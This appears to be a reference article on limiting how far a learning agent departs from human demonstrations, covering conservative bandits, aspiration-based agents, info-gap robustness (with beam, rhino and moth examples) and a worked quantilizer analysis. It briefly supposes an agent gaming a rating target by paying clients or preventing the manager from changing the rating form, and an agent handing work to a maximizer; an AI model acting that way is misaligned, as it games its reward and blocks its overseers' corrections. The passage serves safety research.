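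One test of the method used a five-by-five grid where moves sometimes go astray. The baseline scored 0.4, and the best possible policy scored 0.6. Over 100,000 repetitions, ordinary learning beat the baseline on average but fairly often produced disastrous policies, because an action recorded once or twice could look excellent by luck. One variant of the method may use rarely recorded actions less often than the baseline does, but never more often. It stayed above the baseline even in the worst 1 percent of runs, although it lacks the original method's proven guarantee. On other simulated tasks with a poor baseline, copying the baseline was less useful, and ordinary learning did better when there was little recorded data.

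The requirement passes the first test here, but the count threshold does not. Laroche and colleagues give a formula for a threshold that would ensure safety. A calculation for this reference puts the threshold for their grid at about 8 million observations of every action in every situation, for 95 percent confidence that the new policy falls at most 0.1 short. Their experiments worked well with thresholds of 10 or 20, which they chose by trying different values. Such trials are easy to run in a simulator, but the agency would be running them on its clients.

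Both methods also compare only recorded rewards. If the agency recorded only ratings, a policy could pass every check while its unrecorded harm increased.

### Spending a share of the baseline

An agent that may never fall below the baseline has little room to try anything new. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, therefore let it lose a fixed share of what the baseline would have earned. In their example, a company wants to test new versions of its website but needs cash, so its total earnings must never fall below 90 percent of what the old website would have earned by that point.

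The agent's budget is the amount by which its total exceeds that floor. Before trying an option, the agent pessimistically estimates what the budget would be afterward. If the estimate is negative, the agent uses the default instead, which rebuilds the budget.

Suppose the travel agency's default bookings average 50 points and the permitted loss is 10 percent. The floor is then 45 points per booking, and each default booking adds 5 points to the budget. The table, calculated for this reference, shows how much exploration this budget allows.

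| Worst result of a new choice | Cost to the budget | Default bookings needed first | Largest share of new choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 | 1 | 50% |
| 30 | 15 | 3 | 25% |
| 0 | 45 | 9 | 10% |
| −1,000 | 1,045 | 209 | 0.5% |

How much the agent can explore depends far more on the assumed worst result than on the 10 percent. If a new choice could cause the billion-point disaster described earlier, the agent would have to make about 200 million default bookings before trying it. Wu and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that every option's average reward lies between 0 and 1. Under that assumption, they prove that their agent stays above the floor with high probability. The agent loses somewhat more while learning, and this extra loss grows in inverse proportion to the permitted loss. They also prove that no method can avoid an extra loss of roughly this kind.

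The budget may be harder to rebuild when actions have lasting effects. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that an agent can reach a situation from which even the baseline policy has trouble recovering. For example, if a client leaves after three dull dinners, the agency will not win them back by returning to its old choices.

Whether the permitted loss passes the first test depends on who uses it. The company that needs cash gets its 10 percent figure from its accounts. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) describes the same number as how conservative "we want" the learner to be, which makes it a preference.

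A percentage can also fail the second test. If the average rating is 50, 90 percent of it is 45. If the agency adds 100 points to every rating, 90 percent of the new average is 135, which is 35 on the old scale. Relabeling the ratings has loosened the requirement by 10 points. Revenue doesn't have this problem because zero revenue means the same thing however the agency records it.

### Inferring what the demonstrator would accept

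An average is a poor guide to what the demonstrator would tolerate in a particular case. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025) assumes that people demonstrate behavior they find acceptable, not necessarily the best they can imagine. A novice may be happy with any landing that doesn't crash the spacecraft, even a slow and jerky one.

One approach treats the demonstrator's standards as ceilings on cost, where cost is a weighted sum of measurable features. The agent knows the features but not the weights or ceilings, which may change from one demonstration to the next. It can still guarantee acceptance by scoring lower than the demonstration on every feature. Its total cost is then lower for any positive weights, so it stays under any ceiling that the demonstration met.

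*Subdominance* measures how far the agent is from this guarantee. For each feature,

subdominance = max(0, b × (agent's cost − demonstrator's cost) + 1)

Training adjusts the slope b, and the agent must outperform a demonstration on a feature by a margin of 1/b to bring the subdominance for that feature to zero. The method then combines subdominance across features and averages it over the demonstrations. The margin helps the result carry over to demonstrations the agent has not seen.

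Suppose one of the woman's bookings involved 20 minutes of travel and 10 of waiting, while the agent's involves 12 minutes of travel and 11 of waiting. With b at 0.5 per minute, the subdominance is 0 for travel and 1.5 for waiting. Saving eight minutes of travel does not make up for the extra minute of waiting, because she may care mostly about waiting.

The agent learns by trial and error to reduce its subdominance. Once it beats a demonstration by the margin on a feature, that demonstration no longer influences training on that feature, so better demonstrations have more effect. Another version compares short stretches of behavior, which lets the agent learn from a good stretch of an otherwise poor demonstration.

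Shah and colleagues tested the method on five simulated control tasks, with 100 mostly mediocre demonstrations of each. The table compares the method's main version with GAIL, an older method that trains an agent until a second network can't distinguish its behavior from the demonstrator's. Each acceptance figure is the agent's rate of guaranteed acceptance divided by the rate for a randomly chosen demonstration, so a figure above 1 means the agent did better than the demonstrators.

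| Task | Average score, demonstrations | Average score, focused satisficing | Acceptance, focused satisficing | Acceptance, GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 116 | 198 | 2.64 | 2.24 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 113 | 268 | 1.03 | 0.00 |
| Hopping robot | 858 | 1,470 | 1.63 | 6.40 |
| Running robot | 686 | 1,591 | 1.93 | 3.99 |
| Walking robot | 891 | 1,688 | 1.44 | 0.00 |

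Focused satisficing beat the demonstrators on every task by both measures, whereas GAIL's acceptance varied widely. When the demonstrations came from inexperienced people landing the spacecraft with a game controller, the main version of focused satisficing averaged 193, against 173 for the people, but the four other versions averaged between −487 and 6.

High acceptance did not always mean good performance. GAIL had the highest acceptance on the hopping robot task but scored 601, well below the demonstrators. A version of focused satisficing that learned its own features had the highest acceptance on the simulated spacecraft task, at 2.24, but its average score was −269.

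The inferred standard does fairly well on the first test because it comes from the demonstrator's behavior, although designers normally choose the features. New demonstrations can also show that it is wrong. It does worse on the second test. If the agency had recorded only total time, the agent's 23 minutes would have been shorter than the woman's 30 by more than the margin, so the subdominance would have been zero. The guarantee also does not cover harms missing from the list of features.

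### Targets the user simply chooses

Often the requirement is just what somebody wants. The manager may have good reasons to prefer an average of 80 that she can't put into words, and she will have to live with the result. Evidence can show that her target is out of reach or that she regrets it, but not that she was wrong to want it. The number still fails the first test if she picked it to justify a q she already liked, and it may fail the second if she would have asked for something different had she been thinking about lost clients instead of ratings.

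*Aspiration-based* agents treat such a target as an instruction and do not try to exceed it. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024), the user specifies a set of acceptable average results on several measures at once. One example in the paper is buying ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each.

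At each step, the agent picks an action by any criterion its designers choose and mixes it with others that balance it out. If the agency wants an average rating of exactly 80, the agent could choose a familiar restaurant that averages 60 three times in seven and one that averages 95 the other four times. Dima and colleagues prove that the agent's expected results fall within the set whenever that is possible. The proof assumes a finite world whose probabilities the agent knows, which is far from deep uncertainty. Any single outcome can also differ widely from the expected result, so they suggest preferring actions that keep the results from varying much.

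Their design does well on part of the second test. Rescaling the measures or moving their zero points doesn't change most of the method, although it does change some of the optional safety criteria.

An agent can still pursue a modest target by extreme means. An agent that needs an average of only 80 might secure it by paying clients for good ratings or by preventing the manager from changing the rating form. Capping the target at 85 would not rule out either method. Shah and colleagues saw a mild version of this in their pole-balancing task, where a rival method kept the pole almost perfectly upright but moved the cart far more than the demonstrators had.

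Defenders of aspiration-based designs reply that the target isn't supposed to provide safety by itself. Many plans can meet a modest target, so designers can choose among them for safety, while an agent that must maximize its score leaves little or no such choice. Dima and colleagues suggest favoring plans close to a default policy learned from people and avoiding situations where a malfunction could make the future very unpredictable. They also suggest keeping some randomness, since a random action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way.

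The reply succeeds only if safe plans exist and the designers can use the criteria to identify them. Randomness helps only if harmful plans are rare among those that meet the target. To favor plans close to the default policy, the designers must choose how to measure distance and how much weight to give it, so they still have to decide how far the agent may depart from that policy.

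## Computing robustness and opportunity with info-gap theory

A requirement defines the result the agency needs, but the agency still has to judge which departures from the demonstrations would achieve that result if its estimates were wrong. Info-gap theory is a way to make this judgment without probabilities. Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Haifa, developed it for problems such as designing a structure without knowing what loads it will have to bear. An *info-gap* is the difference between what people know and what they would need to know to decide reliably. Nobody can measure that difference in advance, so the theory is used to calculate how wrong an estimate could be before each option would miss the requirement.

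### Three ingredients

Ben-Haim (2018), in *Lecture Notes on Robustness and Opportuneness*, introduces the method with a beam that rests on supports at both ends. The analysis has three ingredients:

1. A model of outcomes, R(x, v), gives the result of option x when the uncertain quantity has the value v. For the beam, v is the load on each meter, and the result is the largest bending moment, which measures how strongly the load bends the beam. Under an even load, it equals the load per meter times the length squared, divided by 8.
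2. A family of uncertainty sets, S(h), contains the values of v that differ from the best estimate by no more than the horizon of uncertainty, h. S(0) contains only the estimate. As h grows, the sets expand, and each one contains all the smaller ones.
3. For the beam, the requirement, r_c, is a limit that the bending moment must not exceed.

The family of sets has no largest member, because nobody knows how far off the estimate might be. The analyst has to find the worst case within each set, without having to specify an overall worst case.

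As a made-up example, suppose the beam is 4 meters long, the estimated load is 500 newtons per meter, and the limit on the bending moment is 1,500 newton-meters. If the load exceeds the estimate by h along the whole beam, the moment is (500 + h) × 16/8, or 1,000 + 2h, which reaches the limit when h is 250. The beam's robustness is therefore 250 newtons per meter, meaning the beam is safe as long as the load is nowhere more than that amount above the estimate.

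### The two functions

When larger results are better, the general definition of robustness is

robustness(x, r_c) = max { h : the minimum of R(x, v) over all v in S(h) ≥ r_c }

The robustness of option x is the largest horizon of uncertainty within which even the worst result meets the requirement. If option x misses the requirement even under the best estimate, its robustness is zero. Robust satisficing means choosing the option with the highest robustness.

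Errors can also be favorable, so Ben-Haim defines a second function for a hoped-for *windfall*, r_w, which is well above the requirement:

opportuneness(x, r_w) = min { h : the maximum of R(x, v) over all v in S(h) ≥ r_w }

Opportuneness is the smallest horizon within which at least one value of v would produce the windfall. A smaller number is better because a slight surprise could then be enough. Every value within the robustness horizon meets the requirement, whereas the opportuneness horizon may contain only one value that produces the windfall. For quantities that should be kept small, such as losses or bending moments, the maximum and minimum are swapped and the inequality is reversed.

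Harp and Vesselinov (2018), in *Contaminant remediation decision analysis using information gap theory*, took both the required level and the windfall level from outside the analysis. They studied how much of a contaminant to remove from the soil above an aquifer, in a scenario based on a site at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The requirement was the legal limit on the contaminant's concentration in the water, and the windfall was a stricter level that the law did not impose, such as a health recommendation. The rate at which the contaminant would seep down over the years was uncertain. Their uncertainty sets capped the total squared deviation from the estimated flow, so a single set could contain both flows with one large surge and flows with many small ones.

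### What follows from the definitions

If the requirement equals the result predicted by the best estimate, the robustness is normally zero, because even a tiny unfavorable error causes a failure. For example, with a limit of 1,000 newton-meters, the beam fails if the load exceeds 500. Ben-Haim (2024), in *Vibration Suppression with Uncertain Load*, concludes that a better predicted outcome is not a good reason to prefer one design to another. That is too strong if it means ignoring predictions, since every option's prediction has zero robustness and a better prediction still leaves more room for error. But the result does show that the agency cannot determine from a prediction alone how much room it has.

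Stricter requirements are less robust. Each uncertainty set contains all the smaller ones, so the worst result can only stay the same or get worse as the horizon h grows, and a stricter requirement fails at a smaller h. Lowering the beam's limit from 1,500 to 1,250 cuts its robustness from 250 to 125. Ben-Haim (2000), in *Robust Rationality and Decisions Under Severe Uncertainty*, proved this for any result that varies smoothly enough with the uncertain quantity. He called it a "gambler's theorem" because people must decide how much security to give up for a better result, even though the calculation uses no probabilities.

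He also suggests that people can set the requirement after seeing how robustness varies with it. If lowering the requirement slightly would add a lot of robustness, they may decide to accept less. This is sensible when the requirement is a preference, and it may show them a good trade-off they hadn't noticed. But a requirement that somebody adjusts until the answer looks attractive fails the first of the three tests.

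In many applications the worst result falls by a fixed amount, s, for each unit of h. Call s the *error scale*. The two functions then become

robustness = (estimated result − r_c) / s

opportuneness = (r_w − estimated result) / s

Under these formulas, the robustness curves of two options cross when one has a better estimate but a larger error scale. That option is more robust when the requirement is demanding, because the other option's estimate barely meets it or falls short. As the requirement drops, the option with the smaller error scale gains robustness faster and eventually overtakes the other, so the preferred option depends on the requirement. If the estimates are equal, the option with the smaller error scale is more robust at every requirement that the estimate exceeds.

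In these formulas, a better estimated value with the same error scale improves both robustness and opportuneness. A larger error scale with the same estimated value improves opportuneness but reduces robustness. For example, suppose two investments both have an estimated value of 100, and the investor needs 90 and hopes for 130. Going from an error scale of 10 to one of 20 reduces robustness from 1 to 0.5 and improves opportuneness from 3 to 1.5. The more volatile investment can more easily fall short of 90, but it can also more easily reach 130. Ben-Haim (2001), in *Decision trade-offs under severe info-gap uncertainty*, found this conflict for portfolios of assets with equal estimated values. He expects most people to resolve it by ranking options by robustness and using opportuneness for fine-tuning.

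### Choosing how to save the Sumatran rhino

By the mid-1980s only a few small populations of the Sumatran rhino survived. In *Robust Decision-Making under Severe Uncertainty for Conservation Management*, Regan, Ben-Haim and colleagues (2005) reworked a 1987 analysis of how to save them. They compared moving animals to other sites, creating a new reserve, and breeding rhinos in captivity. The table gives their estimates of how likely each threat was to be the main cause of decline, and of a population's chance of surviving 30 years under each option.

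| Threat | Probability of threat | Survival if moved | Survival with new reserve | Survival with captive breeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poaching | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Loss of habitat | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Demographic accidents | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Disease | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Expected chance of survival | | 0.095 | 0.14 | 0.195 |

Demographic accidents are runs of bad luck, such as too few female births, that can wipe out a small population. Each option's expected chance of survival is the sum of its four survival figures, each multiplied by the probability of the corresponding threat. Captive breeding has the highest expected chance, 19.5 percent, and nearly half of that comes from its excellent performance against poaching.

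Regan and colleagues then let every number in the table be wrong by a fraction of up to h. At h = 0.2, for instance, the 0.90 could be as low as 0.72. They kept every number between 0 and 1 and made the probabilities of the four threats add up to 1.

In the worst case, every survival figure falls by the full fraction h, and probability shifts from the other threats to demographic accidents, against which every option does worst or joint worst. This shift hurts captive breeding most, since its chance of survival there is only 1 percent. For h up to 1, the worst expected chances are

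captive breeding: (1 − h) × (0.195 − 0.185h)

new reserve: (1 − h) × (0.14 − 0.05h)

moving animals: (1 − h) × (0.095 − 0.045h)

These formulas, and the percentages in the next table, were calculated for this reference from the published estimates and uncertainty sets.

| Horizon of uncertainty, h | Moving animals | New reserve | Captive breeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5% | 14.0% | 19.5% |
| 0.2 | 6.9% | 10.4% | 12.6% |
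| 0.4 | 4.6% | 7.2% | 7.3% |
| 0.6 | 2.7% | 4.4% | 3.4% |
| 0.8 | 1.2% | 2.0% | 0.9% |

The reserve overtakes captive breeding at a horizon of about 0.41, where both have a worst expected chance of about 7 percent. Regan and colleagues report the same reversal at about 0.15. On the recalculated curves, the reserve is therefore the better choice only if the estimates could be wrong by more than about two fifths, rather than the roughly one seventh implied by the published curves.

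If the managers require a 12 percent chance of survival, captive breeding is the most robust option, with a robustness of 0.22 against 0.11 for the reserve. If they accept 5 percent, the reserve is the most robust, at 0.55 against 0.51 for captive breeding. No option can meet a requirement of 20 percent, even if every estimate is right. When no option can meet the requirement, Regan and colleagues suggest lowering it or looking for other options.

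The paper does not calculate opportuneness, but it can be calculated from the paper's numbers. If managers hope for a 30 percent chance of survival, the opportuneness is about 0.29 for captive breeding and 0.71 for the reserve, where lower is better. Managers who require a 12 percent chance therefore face no conflict, because captive breeding is both more robust and more opportune, but those who require 5 percent have to choose between a slightly more robust reserve and a much more opportune breeding program.

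Conservationists tried captive breeding, but according to Regan and colleagues, it had failed to increase rhino numbers by 2005, and capturing wild rhinos had harmed some populations. This is weak evidence for the info-gap answer, because wrong estimates are only one possible explanation. The analysis may also have omitted a threat, or the estimates may have been right and the rhinos unlucky. The horizon h covers only errors in the listed estimates. Regan and colleagues also note that several threats probably act at once, although their analysis assumes otherwise for simplicity.

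Most of the estimates are judgments made for illustration. Using fractional errors is also a choice, and it treats small numbers as if they were known precisely. At h = 0.4, the 90 percent survival chance can fall by 36 percentage points, but the 1 percent chance can move by only 0.4 percentage points.

### The innovation dilemma

Ben-Haim uses the term *innovation dilemma* for a choice between a new option that looks better and a familiar one that people understand better. *Managing innovation dilemmas* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives examples including new drugs, energy sources and teaching methods, and adds that the dilemma can arise without any new technology.

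*Policy Dilemma of Innovation* (Ben-Haim, Osteen and Moffitt, 2013) applied info-gap theory to the Light Brown Apple Moth, an Australian insect found in Berkeley, California, in 2007. Officials feared crop losses of up to $2.6 billion a year and began an eradication program that included aerial pheromone spraying. Several University of California entomologists replied that the moth had been in the state for decades, was not damaging crops, and could not be eradicated. After public protests and lawsuits, a court suspended the spraying in 2008. Officials later concluded that eradication was no longer feasible, and the program ended in 2021.

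The analysis reduces this dispute to two options for a single year. Its figures, in billions of dollars, are typical of those in the real dispute.

| Option | Program cost | Estimated damage | Estimated total loss | Error scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.20 |
| Intervene | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Intervening looks much better on the estimates. It is also much less predictable, because the program might fail to stop the moth and could cause harm of its own, such as injury to people's health. Since smaller losses are better, the formula for robustness is

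robustness = (largest acceptable loss − estimated total loss) / error scale

The next table, calculated with this formula, shows how robustness changes with the largest loss that the policy maker will accept.

| Largest acceptable loss | Robustness of doing nothing | Robustness of intervening |
|---|---|---|
| $1.0 billion | 0 | 0.65 |
| $1.1 billion | 0 | 0.84 |
| $1.36 billion | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| $1.7 billion | 3.0 | 1.9 |
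| $2.0 billion | 4.5 | 2.5 |

The curves cross at about $1.4 billion. A policy maker who has to keep losses below that figure should intervene, and one who can tolerate larger losses should do nothing. Intervention looks better under the best estimate in both cases, so the more tolerant policy maker would choose the option that looks worse under that estimate.

The choice depends on how large an error the policy maker considers believable, as well as on the crossing point. Intervention is more robust than doing nothing only where its robustness is below about 1.3, so damage exceeding the estimate by 1.3 error scales could already break the limit. Ben-Haim and colleagues suppose that the policy maker considers errors of "a few" units believable, in which case neither option can reliably keep losses below $1.4 billion. To withstand an error of three units, the policy maker would have to accept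 a loss of $1.7 billion by doing nothing or $2.29 billion by intervening, so doing nothing is the better choice.

The decision therefore depends on how large a loss is acceptable and how large an error is believable. Someone who can judge the believable error could compare the options' worst results at that size of error, which is one reason critics say info-gap theory is maximin under another name.

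The error scales matter just as much. Ben-Haim and colleagues let the analyst take them from past data or expert judgment, or use the estimated damage if neither is available. Using the estimated damage here would raise the error scale for doing nothing from 0.20 to 1.10 and leave the scale for intervening at 0.55. Intervention would then be more robust at every acceptable loss above $0.64 billion, and the curves would never cross. The dilemma exists only because the analysis treats the damage from doing nothing as fairly well known, although the entomologists expected none.

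Chisholm and Wintle (2012), in *Choosing ecosystem service investments that are robust to uncertainty across multiple parameters*, found the same sensitivity in South Africa, where they compared conserving native vegetation with planting pines. When they assumed carbon and water prices were equally uncertain in relative terms, the more robust choice depended on the required return. When they made the carbon price substantially more uncertain than the water price, conservation became the more robust investment. They advise analysts to use everything they know about the relative sizes of the errors, or at least to justify treating them as equal.

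An info-gap analysis can also include probabilities. In a two-year version of the moth problem, Ben-Haim and colleagues weighted three groups of experts by how much the policy maker believed them: optimists who thought the moth harmless, activists who wanted to intervene, and pessimists who thought intervention useless. With weights of 20, 40 and 40 percent, the robustness curves crossed at a loss of about $2.2 billion. With weights of 70, 15 and 15 percent, doing nothing was the most robust option at every acceptable loss. Weighting the experts makes sense if the policy maker has grounds for the weights. Under deep uncertainty there may be none, and the result then depends on weights that no evidence supports.

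### Departing from demonstrations as an innovation

An agent that can copy its demonstrators or depart from them faces an innovation dilemma. Copying the woman at the travel agency is the familiar option, with a modest estimated result and a long record. Choosing only her highest-rated kinds of booking has a better estimated result, but its hidden cost is harder to know. The agent then takes each remaining action 1/q times as often as she did, so an error of one point in her average hidden cost, k, can lower its result by up to 1/q points. Both the estimated result and the error scale rise as q falls, just as they do when the policy maker moves from doing nothing to intervening.

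Robust satisficing therefore does not always favor staying close to the demonstrations. Exact copying averages 50 before any hidden cost, so it has no robustness if the agency needs an average of 80 to break even. Only an agent that departs from the demonstrations has any chance of meeting that requirement. If 40 would be enough, a more faithful copy may withstand larger errors than a selective agent. Familiar options are not always safe, either. Doing nothing about the moth was the better-understood option, but its estimated loss was $1.1 billion.

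The agency can choose any q in a continuous range instead of choosing between two options, and each value of q has its own robustness curve. For a given requirement, the most robust q is a possible stopping point. Robustness is the margin between the estimated result and the requirement, divided by the error scale. Moving further from the demonstrations therefore adds robustness only if the margin grows by a larger percentage than the error scale. When it no longer does, the agent should stop, even though its estimated result may still be rising. If surprises can be good as well as bad, opportuneness keeps improving beyond that point, so an agency hoping for a windfall has a reason to go further.

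This answer is more definite than "be careful", and the agency can calculate it without knowing the probability of any loss. But the agency needs an error scale for every setting of the dial. The record can help to supply one for settings near the demonstrations, but the agency may have to rely on expert judgment for settings far from them, as the policy maker did for the moth program.

### Uses in machine learning

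A short search of preprints and the web found no work that applies info-gap theory directly to a learning agent, though such work may exist. Ben-Haim and colleagues list related applications, including wireless sensor networks, how animals forage, and the reliability of neural networks that detect structural damage. The neural network study, published by Pierce, Worden and Manson in 2006, assesses a network's judgments, not how far an agent should depart from its teachers.

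The closest established field is *robust reinforcement learning*, which trains agents to do well when their model of the world is wrong. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) scores each policy by its expected total reward under the worst model in an uncertainty set, and aims to find the policy with the highest score. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) also scores policies by their worst case, but uses a different representation of uncertainty, which the agent updates as it learns.

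In robust reinforcement learning, the designer normally fixes the size of the uncertainty set and looks for the best guaranteed result, whereas in info-gap theory the designer fixes the required result and looks for the largest set in which it is still guaranteed. Either approach could provide the other's answer. For example, the designer could train an agent at many set sizes and record the best guaranteed result each time, which would show the greatest robustness achievable for each required result. The designer would still have to choose the center and shape of the sets.

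Other researchers have started from the requirement. *Aspiration-based Q-Learning* presents algorithms for agents that learn to satisfice, and suggests that they could be combined with quantilizers. Such an agent would have a target and a limit on how selectively it copies demonstrated behavior, but someone would still have to decide how much error the combination should withstand.

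## A worked example: how selectively to copy

A quantilizer's error scale follows from how it chooses, so the agency doesn't have to ask experts for one. If the proxy score leaves out only costs, the error scale is 1/q, and the agency can calculate the most robust q exactly.

### How a quantilizer chooses

Working down from the highest proxy score, Jessica Taylor's quantilizer multiplies each action's probability by 1/q until the total reaches one, and the last action gets only what is left. Suppose the woman at the travel agency uses three restaurants for one client:

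| Restaurant | Proxy score | Demonstrator | Quantilizer, q = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trattoria | 90 | 20% | 50% |
| Grill | 70 | 30% | 50% |
| Bistro | 40 | 50% | 0% |

At q = 0.4 the factor is 2.5, which takes the trattoria from 20 percent to 50. The same factor would take the grill from 30 percent to 75, but only 50 percent remains.

The fraction q is a share of the demonstrator's probability, not of the number of options. A reader of *Explained Simply: Quantilizers*, an introductory forum post, worries that a very capable agent could fill the top of the list with thousands of trivial variations on one dangerous plan. Another reader replies that the candidates come from a learned model of someone trustworthy, so variations that person would almost never choose have almost no probability, however many there are.

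The same discussion explains how to run a quantilizer. Designers draw many actions from the model of the demonstrator to find the score that marks the top fraction q, then draw again until an action beats that score. The second step takes 1/q draws on average, so 2.5 draws at q = 0.4 and a hundred at q = 0.01. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes a similar method that works directly on the recorded demonstrations. It ranks them by total reward, keeps a top percentage that someone must still choose, and trains an imitator on those.

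### The guarantee

Suppose that no action has a negative hidden cost, and that hidden costs average at most k when the demonstrator acts. Write M(q) for the average proxy score of the top fraction q. Taylor proved that

expected true result ≥ M(q) − k/q

Carey gives a full proof, which needs only two steps in this case:

1. The quantilizer takes no action more than 1/q times as often as the demonstrator does.
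2. An action contributes its probability times its hidden cost to the average. Since no cost is negative, each contribution grows by a factor of at most 1/q, so their sum is at most k/q.

Subtracting this from the average proxy score gives the guarantee. The second step fails if hidden costs can be negative. The bistro might have hidden benefits that offset large hidden costs at the trattoria, and an agent that dropped the bistro would lose those benefits while still incurring the costs.

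The guarantee sets a minimum for the expected result but does not rule out a disaster. The billion-point disaster described earlier adds one point to k. If it is the only hidden cost, the expected result for the agent in the running example is at least 80 − 2.5, or 77.5, at q = 0.4, although the disaster may now be 2.5 times as likely. At q = 0.01, the guaranteed minimum is 99.5 − 100, or −0.5.

*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to agents whose actions affect the situations they face next, by treating the unknown cost as an unknown penalty within the reward. The best policy of this kind depends only on the present situation, and the post gives an efficient algorithm for finding it. But the method assumes that costs at different steps are independent, so it doesn't cover a harm that happens only after three tasting menus in a row. MIRI lists repeated decisions among the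 cases that ordinary quantilizers handle badly.

### Why no other strategy has a better guarantee

No strategy whose maximum likelihood ratio is 1/q can guarantee more than M(q) − k/q. Nobody knows which actions carry the hidden costs, so they might all fall on the action whose probability the strategy raised most, and its average hidden cost would then be k/q. Its average proxy score can't exceed M(q), because a quantilizer already gets the highest score possible under a cap of 1/q by raising the best actions to the cap and dropping the rest.

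Best-of-n draws n actions and takes the one with the highest score. In the running example, best-of-10 makes the very highest-scoring actions ten times as likely as the demonstrator did, just as the quantilizer does by choosing from the top tenth. But best-of-10 averages 90.9 points against the quantilizer's 95, because it sometimes draws ten poor actions. Best-of-n is easier to run, and *Explained Simply* notes that it is optimal by other criteria.

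In the running example, leaving out the very highest scores weakens the agent's guarantee, even though those scores may seem the most suspicious. *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* considers an agent that chooses between the 90th and 99th percentiles. This agent averages 94.5 points and has a maximum ratio of 11.1. An agent that chooses from the whole top tenth averages 95 points and has a maximum ratio of 10, so its guarantee is better for every k.

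The cutoff helps only if the agency has some idea where the harm is. If all the hidden harm is in the top 1 percent, choosing from the top tenth multiplies it by ten, while the agent with the cutoff avoids it entirely. One contributor adds that someone who knew the distribution of the errors could calculate the best percentile and always take the action at that percentile, but small mistakes about the distribution can change the answer substantially. Under deep uncertainty, the agency doesn't know the distribution.

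A strategy has no guarantee if it ever takes an action that the demonstrator never takes, because that action's hidden cost could be any size without affecting k. Carey points out that this also applies to agents that maximize a weighted sum of proxy score and closeness to the demonstrations. When actions vary continuously, like the dose of a drug, each exact action has zero probability under the demonstrator, so an agent that settles on one has an infinite likelihood ratio, however much weight its designers gave to imitation.

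### From the guarantee to a stopping point

Nobody at the agency knows k, so we treat it as the horizon of uncertainty, h. The best estimate is that the ratings leave nothing out. The uncertainty set S(h) contains every pattern of hidden costs that averages at most h under the demonstrator. The derivation below is original to this reference.

The worst expected result in S(h) is M(q) − h/q. It meets the requirement as long as h is no greater than q times the margin between M(q) and r_c, so

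robustness = q × (M(q) − r_c)

or zero if M(q) is below the requirement. This is the earlier formula, margin divided by error scale, with an error scale of 1/q.

To find the best q, note that q × M(q) is what the top fraction contributes to the demonstrator's own average score. The robustness is therefore a sum with one term for each action in that fraction:

demonstrator's probability × (proxy score − r_c)

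With a requirement of 60, the trattoria contributes 0.2 × 30, or 6, and the grill contributes 0.3 × 10, or 3. The bistro would contribute 0.5 × (−20), or −10. Keeping the trattoria and the grill gives a robustness of 9, at q = 0.5. Keeping only the trattoria gives 6. Keeping all three gives a sum of −1, so exact copying misses the requirement even without hidden costs.

The same reasoning works for any set of scores. Demonstrations add to the sum if they score above the requirement and subtract from it if they score below, so robustness is largest when the agent copies exactly those that score above the requirement, in the same proportions as the demonstrator. No other kind of agent can be more robust against this set of errors, because for any agent, a quantilizer with the same maximum ratio has at least as good a guarantee.

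This agent is also easy to run. It draws a booking from a model of the woman's behavior, checks the score, and draws again until a booking scores above 60. This procedure is Herbert Simon's satisficing search with the required score as the aspiration level, except that the agent searches the model and books only the dinner it accepts.

Choosing from the woman's own behavior also answers an objection that MIRI raises to satisficing. An agent that accepts anything good enough might build a maximizer to do the job, because the result would surely be good enough. If the woman would hand her work to a maximizer once in a million nights, an agent copying her top 40 percent would do this at most 2.5 times in a million nights.

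### The running example

The running example's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, so M(q) is 100 − 50q and

robustness = q × (100 − 50q − r_c)

| q | Average proxy score | Factor on hidden costs | Robustness, requirement 60 | Robustness, requirement 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (copying) | 50 | 1 | 0 | 20 |
| 0.7 | 65 | 1.43 | 3.5 | 24.5 |
| 0.4 | 80 | 2.5 | 8 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 10 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
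| 0.01 | 99.5 | 100 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Copying averages only 50 points, so it fails a requirement of 60 even without hidden costs. The most robust agent copies the top 40 percent (q = 0.4) and can withstand hidden costs averaging 8 points under the demonstrator. Agents at q = 0.7 and q = 0.1 can both withstand only 3.5 points. At q = 0.7, the agent multiplies hidden costs by just 1.43 but has only 5 points to spare, while at q = 0.1 it has 35 points to spare but multiplies hidden costs by ten.

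At a requirement of 30, exact copying does well, with a robustness of 20. Choosing from the top 70 percent raises the robustness to 24.5. A manager could reasonably decline that gain, because the guarantee for exact copying holds even if some hidden costs are negative.

Best-of-n is less robust here. At a requirement of 60, it does best with three or four draws, which give a robustness of 5.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* objects that a quantilizer has little advantage over the model it copies, because it is more dangerous to the extent that it is more powerful. Power and danger both rise as q falls, but not at the same rate. Lowering q from 1 to 0.5 adds 25 points to the average score and at most k points of hidden cost, so it improves the guarantee whenever k is below 25. Lowering q from 0.1 to 0.01 adds 4.5 points to the average score and up to 90k points of hidden cost, so it improves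 the guarantee only if k is below 0.05. The objection is therefore a good one against very small values of q.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a different model. It shows that a sufficiently capable agent maximizing a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy is specified in astronomical detail, but a sufficiently restrained agent can use the same proxy to improve on current performance. The paper calls this "Goldilocks' law".

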